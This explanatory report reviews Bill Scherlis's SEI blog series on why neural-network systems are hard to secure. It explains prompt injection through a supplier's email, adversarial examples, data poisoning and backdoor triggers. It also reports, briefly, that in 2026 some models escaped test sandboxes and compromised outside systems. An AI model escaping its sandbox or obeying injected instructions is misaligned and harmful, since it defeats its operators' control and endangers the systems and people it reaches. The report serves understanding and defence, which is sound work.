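# Bill Scherlis's SEI blog series on weaknesses and vulnerabilities in modern AI

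## What is the series, and what background does it assume?

In 2024 William (Bill) Scherlis, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, published a series of posts on the blog of the university's Software Engineering Institute (SEI), a research centre that works largely for the US Department of Defense. The series is about why systems built on neural networks are hard to make secure and safe. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Searches for this report found no copy of the posts, so the report gives no titles or exact dates for them and credits Scherlis with a view only where another source supports it.

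The subject takes its vocabulary from computer security, along with institutions for handling discovered flaws. The systems it studies come from machine learning. Scherlis and the SEI both came to neural networks after decades of work on ordinary software and how it fails.

### The institute and the author

The SEI says it has worked with the Defense Department, other government agencies and private companies since 1984. Carnegie Mellon University said in 2021 that the SEI was one of ten federally funded research and development centers that the department sponsors. These centers are outside organizations that the government pays to do long-term technical work.

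The institute's CERT Division, which takes its name from "computer emergency response team", was created because of the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in November 1988 and brought thousands of machines to a halt. One of the ways it got in was through a buffer overflow, a flaw in which a program sets aside a fixed space in memory for incoming data but does not check the data's length. Data that doesn't fit spills into neighbouring memory, where an attacker can plant instructions for the machine to execute. In a 2015 post for the SEI, the researcher David Keaton traced the creation of CERT to flaws of this kind, beginning with the worm.

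CERT became a clearing house for reports of flaws in products. Its analysts check each report and work out which companies' products have the flaw. The companies then get time to write a repair, known as a patch, before users are publicly told to install it. The SEI has since extended this arrangement to AI. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Incident Response Team, which *Artificial Intelligence Engineering*, an index of the SEI's posts, describes as the first of its kind. Greg Touhill, who has directed the CERT Division, said in Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question* that people worried about an AI system should report it through the same channel as any other vulnerability. He said CERT shares information with more than 3,900 companies.

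Scherlis helped design the original arrangement. Early in his career, he left Carnegie Mellon for six years at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds speculative research for the US military. While there, he worked with three colleagues on the concept of operations for CERT-like organisations, according to *Dr. William L. Scherlis*, a biography from SERC, a systems-engineering research centre. Hundreds of these organisations now operate in more than 90 countries.

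Scherlis kept working on the same concerns later in his career. He chaired the National Research Council committee behind *Critical Code*, a 2010 report on the military's ability to produce the software it needs, and was acting chief technology officer of the SEI in 2012 and early 2013. According to DARPA's *Dr William Scherlis*, written for a talk in December 2022, he returned to the agency to run its Information Innovation Office from September 2019 to May 2022, leading the managers of its information technology programs. He then went back to Carnegie Mellon as a professor and special advisor to the SEI.

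His own research is on software assurance, which seeks good grounds for confidence that a program will do what it should. SERC describes a focus on properties that "tend to defy conventional testing and analysis", such as safe concurrency. When two parts of a program run at the same time, they may interfere with each other only if their steps occur in a particular order, so the program can pass a thousand test runs and still fail on the next. Testing a neural network poses a related problem, because the inputs that make it fail may look much like the ones it handles well.

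The SEI published a good deal on AI in the same year. It produced a white paper on language models in cybersecurity with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and OpenAI Recommend Ways To Evaluate Large Language Models* summarises the paper's view that such models could help security professionals, but that evaluators should try them on real and complex scenarios. In October 2024 the institute released a white paper on "counter AI" and version 1.0 of a tool for machine learning test and evaluation. In defence purchasing, "test and evaluation" is a standard term for gathering evidence in a planned way, before and during use, on whether a system does what its users need. Scherlis also wrote the blog's round-up of its ten most-visited posts of the year, which is listed in its *Machine Learning* index.

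### How a neural network gets its behaviour

AI Sweden, the Swedish national centre for applied AI, divides the life of a machine learning system into two stages. During training, developers combine data, a model architecture (the mathematical structure of the network) and a training algorithm to produce a trained model. During inference, people apply the model to new inputs.

A network with a single weight, *w*, shows what the training algorithm does. The network multiplies its input by *w* to get its output. In one training example, the input is 2 and the correct output is 3. If *w* starts at 0.5, the output is 1, which is too low. The algorithm measures the error with a loss function, here the squared difference (2*w* − 3)², which is 4. The slope of that function at *w* = 0.5 is −8, so raising *w* slightly will reduce the loss. The algorithm raises *w* by a small step, say 0.05 × 8 = 0.4,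 to 0.9. The output is then 1.8 and the loss is 1.44. More steps bring *w* close to 1.5, where the loss is zero.

Real networks have millions or billions of weights, but the rule is the same. Each step replaces θ, the full set of weights, with θ − η∇L(θ), where η is the step size, L(θ) is the loss on a batch of examples, and ∇L(θ) is the list of slopes, one for each weight. This procedure is called gradient descent. Nobody writes down how the network should treat a particular input, so engineers can't later open the file and find the line responsible for a mistake.

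A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to produce text. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.30 when *p* is 0.1 and 0.69 when *p* is 0.5. Gradient descent adjusts the network to reduce the loss, which makes it assign higher probability to continuations that occur in the data. Developers then train the network further, on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, to turn the text predictor into an assistant.

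Nearly all well-known LLMs use the transformer architecture, which lets the network draw on any earlier part of the text when it computes the next token. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) dates the transformer to 2017 and OpenAI's first GPT model to 2018, so the technology was about seven years old when Scherlis wrote. By then, security researchers had been working on buffer overflows for more than thirty-five years.

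The division into stages matters for security because an attacker can strike at either one. Developers can address problems that enter during training by retraining the model or adjusting it afterwards, so AI Sweden slightly overstates the case when it describes these problems as permanently baked into the system. But developers cannot simply delete something harmful the model has learned, because it may be spread across many weights that the model also needs for useful tasks.

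### Weakness and vulnerability

Security engineers distinguish between "weakness" and "vulnerability", which are near-synonyms in everyday English. A weakness is a property of a system that can lead to failure or that someone can use against it. A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit in a particular system.

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, has maintained the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of weaknesses, since 2006. According to MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge*, information about a vulnerability locates a specific problem, while information about a weakness helps to explain what allowed the problem to arise. For example, copying data into memory without checking its length is a weakness found in many products. The Morris worm used a vulnerability of this kind in 1988, an unchecked copy in one network service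 on certain machines. A patch removes the vulnerability, but to deal with the weakness, people have to change how they write software, for instance by moving to programming languages that check lengths automatically.

The same distinction applies to neural networks. Many image classifiers will change their answer if someone alters a picture too slightly for a person to notice. This weakness belongs to a whole family of models, but whether it is a vulnerability depends on the system around the model. An attacker gains nothing by fooling a classifier that sorts one person's holiday photographs. If the same classifier controls a door, and strangers can choose what to show its camera, the weakness is a vulnerability for the owner.

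### Safety and security

A weakness can also do harm when nobody is attacking. In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) distinguishes serious misbehaviour by AI systems under non-adversarial conditions from results that attackers can cause with inputs they construct. Roughly, safety means preventing harm, including accidental harm, and security means withstanding an opponent.

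A model that examines chest X-rays may miss a tumour because the hospital's new scanner produces images slightly different from those in the training data. This is a safety failure. It would be a security failure if a fraudster doctored an X-ray so that the model reported a disease and an insurer paid out. The same underlying weakness, an oversensitivity to details that a radiologist would ignore, could cause both.

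A safety engineer can estimate how often a failure will occur under expected conditions and judge whether that rate is tolerable. A model that errs on one ordinary input in a million may be good enough. But that low average rate offers no protection against an attacker, who chooses inputs deliberately and, after finding the one bad input, can submit it every day.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) discuss this division, starting with a case where the two are hard to separate. Developers train language models to refuse dangerous requests as a safety measure, and attackers then find wordings that get around the refusals. The safety measure is therefore effective only to the extent that it withstands deliberate attacks.

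### What there is to protect

Security engineers commonly group failures under three properties. Confidentiality means information reaches only those entitled to it. Integrity means data, models and outputs are correct and nobody has tampered with them. Availability means the system works when people need it.

If a hospital uses an LLM to summarise patients' records, confidentiality fails when the model reveals one patient's diagnosis to another patient. Integrity fails when a summary lists the wrong drug, whether the cause is an attack or an ordinary error. Availability fails when a flood of requests ties up the servers and doctors can't get summaries.

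The definitions are older than modern AI and fit it fairly well, but an AI system has more to protect than a conventional database. The model's weights are valuable in themselves and may contain traces of private training data. Integrity can also fail well before anyone uses the system, as in data poisoning, where an attacker corrupts training data to change how a model behaves. In prompt injection, an attacker places instructions in text that the model will process, such as a letter in the patient's file, so that the model follows them instead of its user's. A successful injection breaches integrity, and it can also breach confidentiality if the planted instruction is to send the file elsewhere.

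Governance, unlike these properties, is the set of rules, roles and checks that determine how a system may be built and used. For example, it covers who may connect the model to the records and who may switch it off.

### What CERT's researchers had already asked

Four years before the series, researchers at the SEI considered whether CERT's way of handling flaws would work for machine learning. In *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems*, Jonathan Spring, April Galyardt and colleagues (2020) conducted a thought experiment in which flaws in machine learning received CVE identifiers. CVE, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, is a public catalogue that gives each known vulnerability its own number, so that people can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. Spring and colleagues traced the consequences for six areas of vulnerability management: discovery, the intake of reports,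 analysis, coordination, disclosure and response.

They considered flaws in both learning algorithms and "model objects", meaning individual trained models. A faulty model usually has an owner whom CERT can contact, but a flaw in a widely used training method may appear in every model trained with it, and no single company can repair them all.

Spring and colleagues concluded that academic researchers knew the flaws in learning algorithms well, but could find no clear line of communication between those researchers and the people who deploy and manage systems that use machine learning. They thought CVE identifiers might open some useful lines of communication and would begin to acquaint the researchers with the concepts of operational security. A thought experiment can support this modest claim, which leaves open whether people who received a CVE warning would be able to do much about it.

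In July 2022 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford programme brought experts together to discuss how vulnerabilities in AI relate to more traditional ones, and CSET (2023) reported on the discussion. *Position* (2024), a paper on vulnerability disclosure from the same year as Scherlis's posts, describes a growing disconnect between established procedures and AI security.

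Later work bears most directly on response, the last of the six areas. *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* (Alhajjar, Romanosky, et al., 2026) examines each part of generative AI systems, from the training data to the user interfaces, and identifies 31 classes of vulnerability. Most of them differ fundamentally from traditional software flaws. Many can be only partly patched, whereas CERT's procedure developed around flaws like the buffer overflow, which a manufacturer can usually fix completely. A catalogue number can still warn the users of a flawed model when no complete fix exists.

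## Why are neural-network systems hard to make secure and safe?

When a program copies data into memory without checking its length, the repair is usually simple. The programmer finds the copying code, adds a check, reruns the tests and releases the new version. Patches sometimes break other things, but the programmer can trace which parts of the program depend on the altered line.

A developer whose model misbehaves has no such line to find. Developers usually train the model further on examples of the right behaviour, but this can change its other answers too. In the single-weight network from the previous section, a weight of 1.5 correctly gives 3 for an input of 2. Suppose a user then finds that an input of 4 gives 6, when the correct answer is 5. Retraining on the new example alone moves the weight to 1.25, which fixes the reported fault but changes the answer for 2 from 3 to 2.5. If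 the network instead multiplies its input by *w* and then adds a second weight, *b*, setting both to 1 gives the right answer in both cases. But the answer for an input of 0, which nobody had complained about, changes from 0 to 1.

Large networks have far more capacity than small ones to learn a correction without changing their other behaviour, and developers mix old examples with the new ones to help keep that behaviour steady. Mixing in old examples protects only the behaviour those examples cover. CSET reported from its 2022 workshop that retraining a model to remove a vulnerability may make it perform worse on normal inputs. The developer also cannot tell from the new weights whether the model has lost the bad behaviour altogether or has only stopped showing it on inputs like the new examples.

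### Examples in place of a specification

Engineers who build aircraft controls or nuclear shutdown systems start by identifying hazards. They work out what the system must do to avoid them, write a specification and then build to it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe three checks. The specification must satisfy the requirements, the finished system must satisfy the specification, and anything in the system that the requirements don't call for must be harmless. As an example of such extra content, they point to software libraries, which engineers install whole even though a program may need only the trigonometric functions.

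These checks are hard to apply to a neural network. Nobody can write down, in terms of pixels, what makes an image a picture of a stop sign, which is why developers use training. They can set an accuracy target of 99%, but that doesn't specify which images the network may get wrong. The training examples stand in for the specification. As Bloomfield and Rushby put it, the hope is that a system that works on those examples will work on all similar ones, and nobody has defined "similar". Checking that any extra behavior is harmless is even harder with an LLM. A hospital that wants summaries of patients' records gets a model that can also write poetry and computer code, and the hospital has no list of what else the model can do.

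A neural network can also learn the wrong lesson from its examples. In *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020), Berghoff, Neu and von Twickel of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security trace the weaknesses peculiar to neural networks to a few root causes, including dependence on training data. They point out that a model learns correlations and cannot by itself tell accidental ones from real causes. If every stop sign in the training photographs stands at a junction, the model may learn to look for junctions, and it will still score well on test photographs taken in the same places.

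Developers rarely control all of this data. To save money, they often get data sets or pre-trained networks from outside suppliers. Berghoff and colleagues cite work in which as many as 30% of the labels in a data set were unintentionally wrong. Deliberate data poisoning is harder to notice. In a 2026 study for RAND, a non-profit research organisation, Alhajjar and colleagues found that training data presented the greatest overall risk of all the components they examined, because a flaw in it can persist in every system built on the model.

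### Weights that people cannot read

A knowledgeable programmer can read an ordinary program and follow what it does. With a deep neural network, the programmer can understand the architecture and training method, but has no practical way to translate the weights into terms a person can follow. As a result, Berghoff and colleagues write, defenders can essentially detect an attack only when the model behaves wrongly. They describe a poisoned model that reads traffic signs correctly until someone sticks a yellow note on a stop sign, which the model then classifies as a speed limit of 100. In ordinary code, a reviewer might find the instruction that checks for the yellow note before anyone exploited it.

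Some machine-learning models are readable. A decision tree, for example, reaches its answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, which people can print out and check. Berghoff and colleagues found that on data in tables, as in much of finance and health care, such models did better than complex networks in most cases. A bank that uses a neural network to score loan applications may therefore be using a model it can't read without getting better results. For images and speech, readable models were not competitive with complex networks.

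Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what the parts of a trained network compute. Warwick Business School credits the field with real insights but argues that it may prove impractical on its own, because a network's function is distributed across vast numbers of interacting weights. This is a prediction, and better tools could prove it wrong. Security is an especially demanding use of this research, though, because a defender wants to know that no bad behaviour remains. Partial understanding of a network can help a developer find the weights behind one bad behaviour and correct it, but it is not enough to rule out others.

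### Inputs that nobody has tried

LeNet-5, an early network for recognising handwritten digits, takes images of 28 by 28 pixels, with 8 bits for each pixel. That allows 2^6272 different images, a number with almost 1,900 digits. Nearly all of them look like static, and the images that people produce occupy a tiny region. Training fits the network's behaviour in that region and leaves it largely unconstrained elsewhere.

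Some of the unconstrained inputs lie very close to ordinary ones. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, each between 0 and 255. A simplified model might multiply each number by a weight of either 0.001 or −0.001, add up the results and label the image "stop sign" if the total is above zero. No person would notice if every number changed by 1. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out, and typically move the total by about 0.4. But an attacker who knows the weights can lower each number that has a positive weight and raise each one that has a negative weight. Every change then lowers the total, which falls by about 150.

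Real networks are more complicated than a sum, but attackers can still use slopes, as gradient descent does. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the input to increase the error, whereas training changes the weights to reduce the error on fixed examples. Engineers call the altered input an adversarial example. Random disturbances, such as dirt on a lens, almost never produce one.

Keeping a model's weights secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can train a substitute model on similar data and build adversarial examples against it. These examples often work on the real target too. One explanation that Berghoff and colleagues discuss is that training data contains "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the right answer but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Two models trained on similar data would pick up the same patterns, so the same changes would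 fool both. If this is right, the models are vulnerable even though they have learned to do what training rewarded, which is to predict the right answer. In 2020 Berghoff and colleagues knew of no general defence that worked reliably against an attacker who understood it.

### Chance, and a single channel for text

Language models pose two further difficulties. The first is randomness. The system usually picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the network assigns, so the same question can get different answers. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a request once in a thousand tries, an attacker who sends it a thousand times has a 63% chance of getting a dangerous answer at least once. Developers can remove the randomness by always taking the most probable token, but the attacker can then vary the wording of the request.

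The other difficulty is that instructions and data reach the model together. Many websites once had a similar problem because they built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. A visitor could type a command, and the database would run it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

An LLM does not separate instructions from data. It receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one sequence of tokens, and it computes the next token from all of them. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give their own instructions priority. But the model learns this priority only from examples, and nothing in the network enforces it. Prompt injection exploits this. The major points of exposure that Alhajjar and colleagues identify include the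 boundaries within prompts, the context window (the text a model can take in at once) and the systems that fetch documents for the model.

### The case for treating AI as software

In *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring emphasize instead that AI is a type of software. Lai was AI security lead at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and Spring, lead author of the SEI's earlier thought experiment on CVE identifiers, was a senior technical adviser there. They complain that discussions of AI "often swirl with mysticism", and argue that its makers should follow the practices the security community already expects of other software. "Secure by design" means that a manufacturer treats its customers' security as a core requirement from the first plans to the product's retirement, and ships products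 that are safe to use without extra cost or much configuration.

They say programs that open model files should guard against hidden code and be written in languages that prevent memory errors. Manufacturers should list models and training data in a software bill of materials, an inventory of what a product contains, and flaws in AI products should get CVE identifiers. Lai and Spring think AI engineers have put off too much of this work, and they compare the accumulated shortcuts to debt on a high-interest credit card. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* applies the same reasoning to evaluation: since AI systems are software, the methods for testing them must be part of established software testing.

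Lai and Spring accept that problems specific to AI will remain. They compare adversarial examples with improper input validation, a long-standing entry in MITRE's list of weaknesses, and call the two conceptually similar but different in practice. A programmer can validate a date of birth by writing a rule for what a date looks like and rejecting everything else, but nobody can write a similar rule to identify photographs that will mislead a classifier.

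Lai and Spring's main disagreement with people who stress the peculiarities of neural networks is about priority. They argue that AI-specific problems matter mainly when the rest of the system is already secure. An attacker who wants to change a model's output can use a crafted input, but can also break into the server through a known flaw and change the output directly. In a 2023 study of testing for the US Air Force, the National Academies similarly judged that the most likely risks to AI-enabled systems come through cyber access to their components, such as the data or the model.

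This is good advice for a classifier that runs inside an organisation's own network, where an outsider has to break in first. It fits an email assistant much less well, because anyone can send the assistant's user a message. If the model follows instructions in that message, the attacker has succeeded without breaking into anything, however well the servers are maintained. Developers of systems that read text from strangers have to deal with the model's own weaknesses at the same time as the conventional ones.

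On most other points the two positions are compatible. Berghoff and colleagues stress how different neural networks are, but they also want developers to combine AI-specific defences with classical security measures, because attackers can get around any single AI-specific defence. Events in 2026 provided evidence for both positions. Several organisations disclosed that their models had escaped from poorly isolated test environments (sandboxes) and compromised outside systems. In October, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which acknowledges that these incidents can be read either as a failure to make models predictable or as a lapse in standard security practice. The signatories called for work on both problems, and for developers to keep models capable of cyberattacks off the internet by default in the meantime. Sandboxes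 are conventional software, and strengthening them reduces how much operators need to predict about the models inside.

### Whether the limits are fundamental

A limit could be fundamental because no possible method would remove it, or because it comes with the way developers build these systems now. The evidence for the second claim is much stronger.

Neural networks are far from meeting the strictest requirements for critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby say that engineers must have "near-complete understanding" of how such a system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them. They consider this infeasible for AI and machine learning. The requirement is so strict because a catastrophic failure in an airliner must occur no more than about once in a billion hours, and testing alone cannot establish a rate that low. Understanding a system also lets engineers conclude more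 from each test. If they know only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, they can give it only about even odds of lasting another 1,000. If they also have strong prior reasons to think it contains no faults, which they may not have for a neural network, the same result can support confidence in roughly the next 10,000 hours.

Most conventional software would fail this standard too. Nobody has a near-complete understanding of a web browser with millions of lines of code. But engineers who need a dependable conventional component can write a small one, keep it separate from the rest and do the analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby propose using such components as guards, which monitor a neural network and block dangerous actions, so that the system's safety does not depend on understanding the network. This works well when the guard can detect danger from simple measurements. A guard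 for a self-driving car, however, has to locate other vehicles, which will probably require a neural network of its own. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore expect real systems to combine guards with some trust in the learned components.

In the RAND study, Alhajjar and colleagues attribute many of the weaknesses in their 31 classes to basic properties of the data, architecture and training goals, which is why the weaknesses can persist from one version of a model to the next. They advise organisations to treat some of these weaknesses as structural risks and manage them with monitoring, restrictions on use and safeguards elsewhere in the system. The latest US government guidance takes a similar approach. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft classification of attacks released in November, describes ways to mitigate attacks and manage their consequences.

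This kind of classification shows which weaknesses engineers can repair with current methods. It can't prove that the rest will never be repairable, and the number 31 depends partly on where the analysts drew the lines between classes. Alhajjar and colleagues compare these weaknesses to architectural ones in traditional computing, some of which engineers eventually designed out. Programmers who switched languages, for example, largely eliminated buffer overflows. Similarly, a language model that reliably separated instructions from data would probably require a different design, because further training of the current design only makes the separation more likely.

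## How can an AI system fail in confidentiality, integrity, availability and governance?

Alhajjar and colleagues derived their 31 classes by breaking generative AI systems into components and looking for weaknesses in each. This helps an engineer who needs to know where to look. A system's owner usually wants to know what could be lost, so it is more useful for them to sort failures by the property they violate. Adding governance to the three usual security properties also covers failures in the organisation around the system.

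An invented example can illustrate all four kinds of failure. A pump manufacturer installs a purchasing assistant built on an LLM. The assistant reads suppliers' emails, looks up past quotes in a price database, answers routine questions by itself and recommends offers to a human buyer. The company has also fine-tuned the model (trained it a little further) on ten years of correspondence with suppliers.

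### Confidentiality

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) names four things to keep private in an AI system: the model's weights, its training data, what users type and what the model answers. *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, by the security firm NCC Group, adds the other programs a model can reach and any secrets that developers write into prompts. The purchasing assistant can reach the price database, which is probably the easiest thing for it to leak.

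The assistant can leak confidential data without being attacked. If a supplier asks why its quote lost, the assistant might explain that a competitor offered the same valve for $212. The database releases that price because the assistant is authorised to see it, and has no information about who will read the reply. A supplier can also seek the price deliberately. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it has authority that the person directing it lacks. The company can prevent this leak by limiting the assistant, while it handles an email, to the records of the supplier who sent it.

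Access rules of this kind don't work for what the model learned in training. A network can predict an arbitrary string, such as an eight-digit discount code, only by memorising it. Its chance of guessing a code it has never seen is one in a hundred million, but it may give a memorised code a probability close to 1. Someone who types the opening words of the old email that contained the code may therefore get the code back.

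A more limited attack reveals only whether a particular record was in the training data. Models tend to have a lower loss on their training examples than on other similar examples, so an attacker who can observe the difference may learn that the manufacturer once negotiated with a certain firm. The National Academies' *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Cybersecurity* (2019), the proceedings of a workshop, already discussed attacks on the confidentiality of training data alongside adversarial examples.

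Attackers can also copy a model through its outputs. They send it many inputs, record the answers and train their own model on the pairs. Simple models take few queries to copy. Suppose the purchasing assistant ranks offers by price plus a fixed charge for each day of delay, and tells each supplier its total. A supplier who submits two quotes that differ only by one day of delay learns the exact charge. An LLM has billions of weights, so attackers can imitate its behaviour but don't recover the weights. The imitation may be all they want, and their queries can look just like those of a busy customer.

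### What counts as a failure of integrity

Specialists disagree about whether a false answer that nobody deliberately caused is an integrity failure. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorized modifications. Queen's University Belfast's *Study of research and guidance on the cyber security of AI*, a literature review published by the UK government, counts only risks with a willing attacker. *Web 3.0 Requires Data Integrity*, on the security writer Bruce Schneier's site, takes a broader view of integrity that includes the accuracy, completeness and quality of data. It treats the "undo" button as a primitive integrity measure.

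The narrower definitions suit a security team that has to decide which attackers to guard against, but the broader one is more useful to the manufacturer's buyer. If the assistant reports a price of $212 when the database lists $221, the company's budget is wrong whether or not anyone caused the error on purpose.

Mistakes like this are hard to spot when language models make them. The National Academies defined a hallucination in 2025 as an answer that looks correct, with a confident tone, numbers and supporting explanations, but is wrong. It may be a factual error, as when a buyer asks who makes a discontinued gasket and the assistant names a plausible firm that never made one. It may also be a failure to take proper account of the context the model has received, such as misreporting a price that the database has just supplied.

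The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures factual errors with a test called AA-Omniscience. According to the firm's *AA-Omniscience* page, the test rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and has no penalty for refusing to answer. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and equal numbers of right and wrong answers give 0. A model with probability *p* of being right therefore gains *p* − (1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1 points on average by answering, so guessing raises its expected score only when *p* is above one half. On a test that counts only correct answers, guessing never lowers the score.

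Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate". Of the questions a model did not answer correctly, this is the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. In one set of 2026 results, the three lowest rates were 1%, 12% and 13%.

A model can have a low hallucination rate and still know little, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. In the same results, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 67%, and a net score of 43. Out of 100 questions, that implies about 67 right answers, 24 wrong ones and 9 that it declined or answered only in part, which makes its hallucination rate about 73%. The manufacturer would need to look at both accuracy and hallucination rate, but it would learn little from either about how reliably a model copies a price out of a database.

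### Instructions in an email

Developers often reduce factual errors by having the model consult documents before it answers. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) points out that this retrieval may make answers more accurate but weaken the system's control over its own instructions, because the documents can contain hostile ones. The purchasing assistant has to read whatever suppliers send, so a dishonest supplier can add a sentence to its quote telling the assistant that all competing offers have expired. If this prompt injection works, the buyer sees one recommendation and a false reason for it.

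Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* compares this mixing of data and commands to the old telephone network, which people could control by whistling until a 1980s standard put control signals on a separate channel.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that prompt injection may be inherent in LLM technology. It advises organisations to design each system so that the organisation can accept the worst outcome the application's permissions allow. By that measure, the manufacturer's risk depends mostly on what the assistant is permitted to do. If it could only make recommendations, the worst outcome would be a bad recommendation, which an alert buyer might catch. But it can also query the whole database and send emails by itself, so an integrity failure caused by a single message could become a confidentiality failure, with the assistant sending out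 every supplier's prices.

### Poison in the training data

Data poisoning takes longer than prompt injection, but its effects also last longer. Banerjee and Aarne divide it into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model worse at its work, which ordinary performance tests will usually reveal. Subversion makes the model serve the attacker's interests. Its crudest form is a systematic political bias, which standard evaluations can detect fairly easily. A backdoor is harder to find because it stays hidden until a trigger activates it, like the yellow note on the stop sign. Banerjee and Aarne worry most about "secret loyalties", where a model would work towards an attacker's goals in many situations without any trigger. They thought the models of the time weren't capable of this.

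Backdoors already exist outside the laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and the text entered the training data for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. Users could exploit the resulting backdoor to bypass the model's safety guardrails.

Very little poisoned data can be enough to compromise a model. Banerjee and Aarne cite work by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They take this as evidence that larger models are more vulnerable, but on its own it shows only that size gives no protection. They also cite a study of 24 models that supports their claim better, since it found that larger models pick up malicious behaviour from minimal poisoned data more quickly. In either case,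 spot checks are close to useless. If a training set has a billion documents and 250 are malicious, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has about one chance in 400 of seeing one.

Clarke and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data. They built on earlier work showing that narrow training data can change a model's behaviour broadly. For instance, fine-tuning on archaic bird names led certain models to adopt a nineteenth-century persona. In one of their own experiments, the poisoned examples were lists of numbers with a trigger, and the unwanted trait was answering in German. A model fine-tuned only on these lists never answered in German, but the backdoor appeared when they mixed in clean examples of the same kind.

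The effect grew as the researchers added clean examples to a fixed number of poisoned ones. In a training set of fixed size, it peaked at intermediate mixtures and almost vanished when the data was all clean or all poisoned. Clean examples had the strongest effect when they closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated instruction data weakened the trait without quite removing it. Taking the trigger out of the poisoned examples eliminated the effect.

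Clarke and colleagues offer a simple regression model as a possible explanation. An even simpler version has only two weights, *a* for the task (listing numbers) and *b* for the trigger. The task is more prominent than the trigger, so it counts three times as much. Every poisoned example contains the task, the trigger and the full trait, so training requires 3*a* + *b* = 1. Many pairs of weights satisfy this, but regularization, a pressure in training to keep weights small, selects the pair with the lowest *a*² + *b*², which is *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.1. The network has mostly linked the trait to the task, so in a different task the trigger produces only a tenth of the trait. Clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the trait, so they add the requirement 3*a* = 0. This makes *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the trigger produces the whole trait wherever it appears.

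The purchasing assistant's training data is close to these conditions. If a dishonest supplier planted some emails over the years, they sit among thousands of honest ones in the same format. An investigator who suspected that supplier might train a test model on its emails alone, find nothing wrong and clear the emails. The experiments used small models, so the effect may not be as strong in the largest ones, but they are still good evidence against judging a batch of data by the effect of training on it alone.

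Findings like these support Banerjee and Aarne's main argument that integrity gets too little attention. Outages cost a company revenue immediately, so the market rewards availability. Confidentiality has at least a RAND framework for protecting model weights, but Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity. Their economic reasoning is convincing for hidden backdoors, because customers can't complain about something they haven't noticed. It is less convincing for integrity in the broad sense, because customers do notice false answers, and public rankings of hallucination rates give developers a reason to reduce them.

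### Availability

A request to an LLM can require far more computation than a request to an ordinary website, and the amount varies widely. A short email might be 200 tokens long, and a contract with its appendices 100,000. The consultancy Cutter warns that attackers can overburden a model with resource-heavy operations, causing poor service or unexpectedly high costs. If the manufacturer pays for its model by the token, the assistant may keep working throughout such an attack, and the manufacturer may not notice it until the bill arrives.

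Overload can also happen by accident. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) describes how one AI model could use so many resources that others fail. In the invented example, a supplier might install its own email assistant. The two assistants could then reply to each other's thank-you messages all night, and the buyers would find in the morning that the service had stopped.

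An AI system can become useless while its servers run normally. Berghoff and colleagues observe that the prevalent attacks on the availability of AI systems corrupt outputs on a large scale, for example by making a spam filter block legitimate messages. If an attacker got the purchasing assistant to classify every honest quote as junk, buyers would see no offers even though the technical staff saw normal response times.

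### Governance

Even if the assistant keeps every secret, reports every price correctly and never goes down, the company can still misuse it. Suppose that after a good first year, the buyers start asking it which suppliers are likely to go bankrupt, and they drop the ones it names. Nobody tested it for this, and no manager approved this use. A supplier who loses a contract this way can't find anyone responsible for the decision.

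*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* argues that human review can be formally in place and still fail if the reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. A buyer who has to approve 300 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each. If a manager reduces this workload by letting the assistant place orders under $5,000 without approval, a prompt injection can cause a real purchase instead of just a bad recommendation. A dishonest supplier who learns of the limit can split a large sale into orders of $4,900.

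The paper lists an institution's capacity to audit, override, assign responsibility and learn from incidents as "organizational integrity", one of five kinds of integrity. This is a very broad use of the word. A separate heading for governance makes it clearer that a corrupted training set and an overworked buyer call for different remedies from different people.

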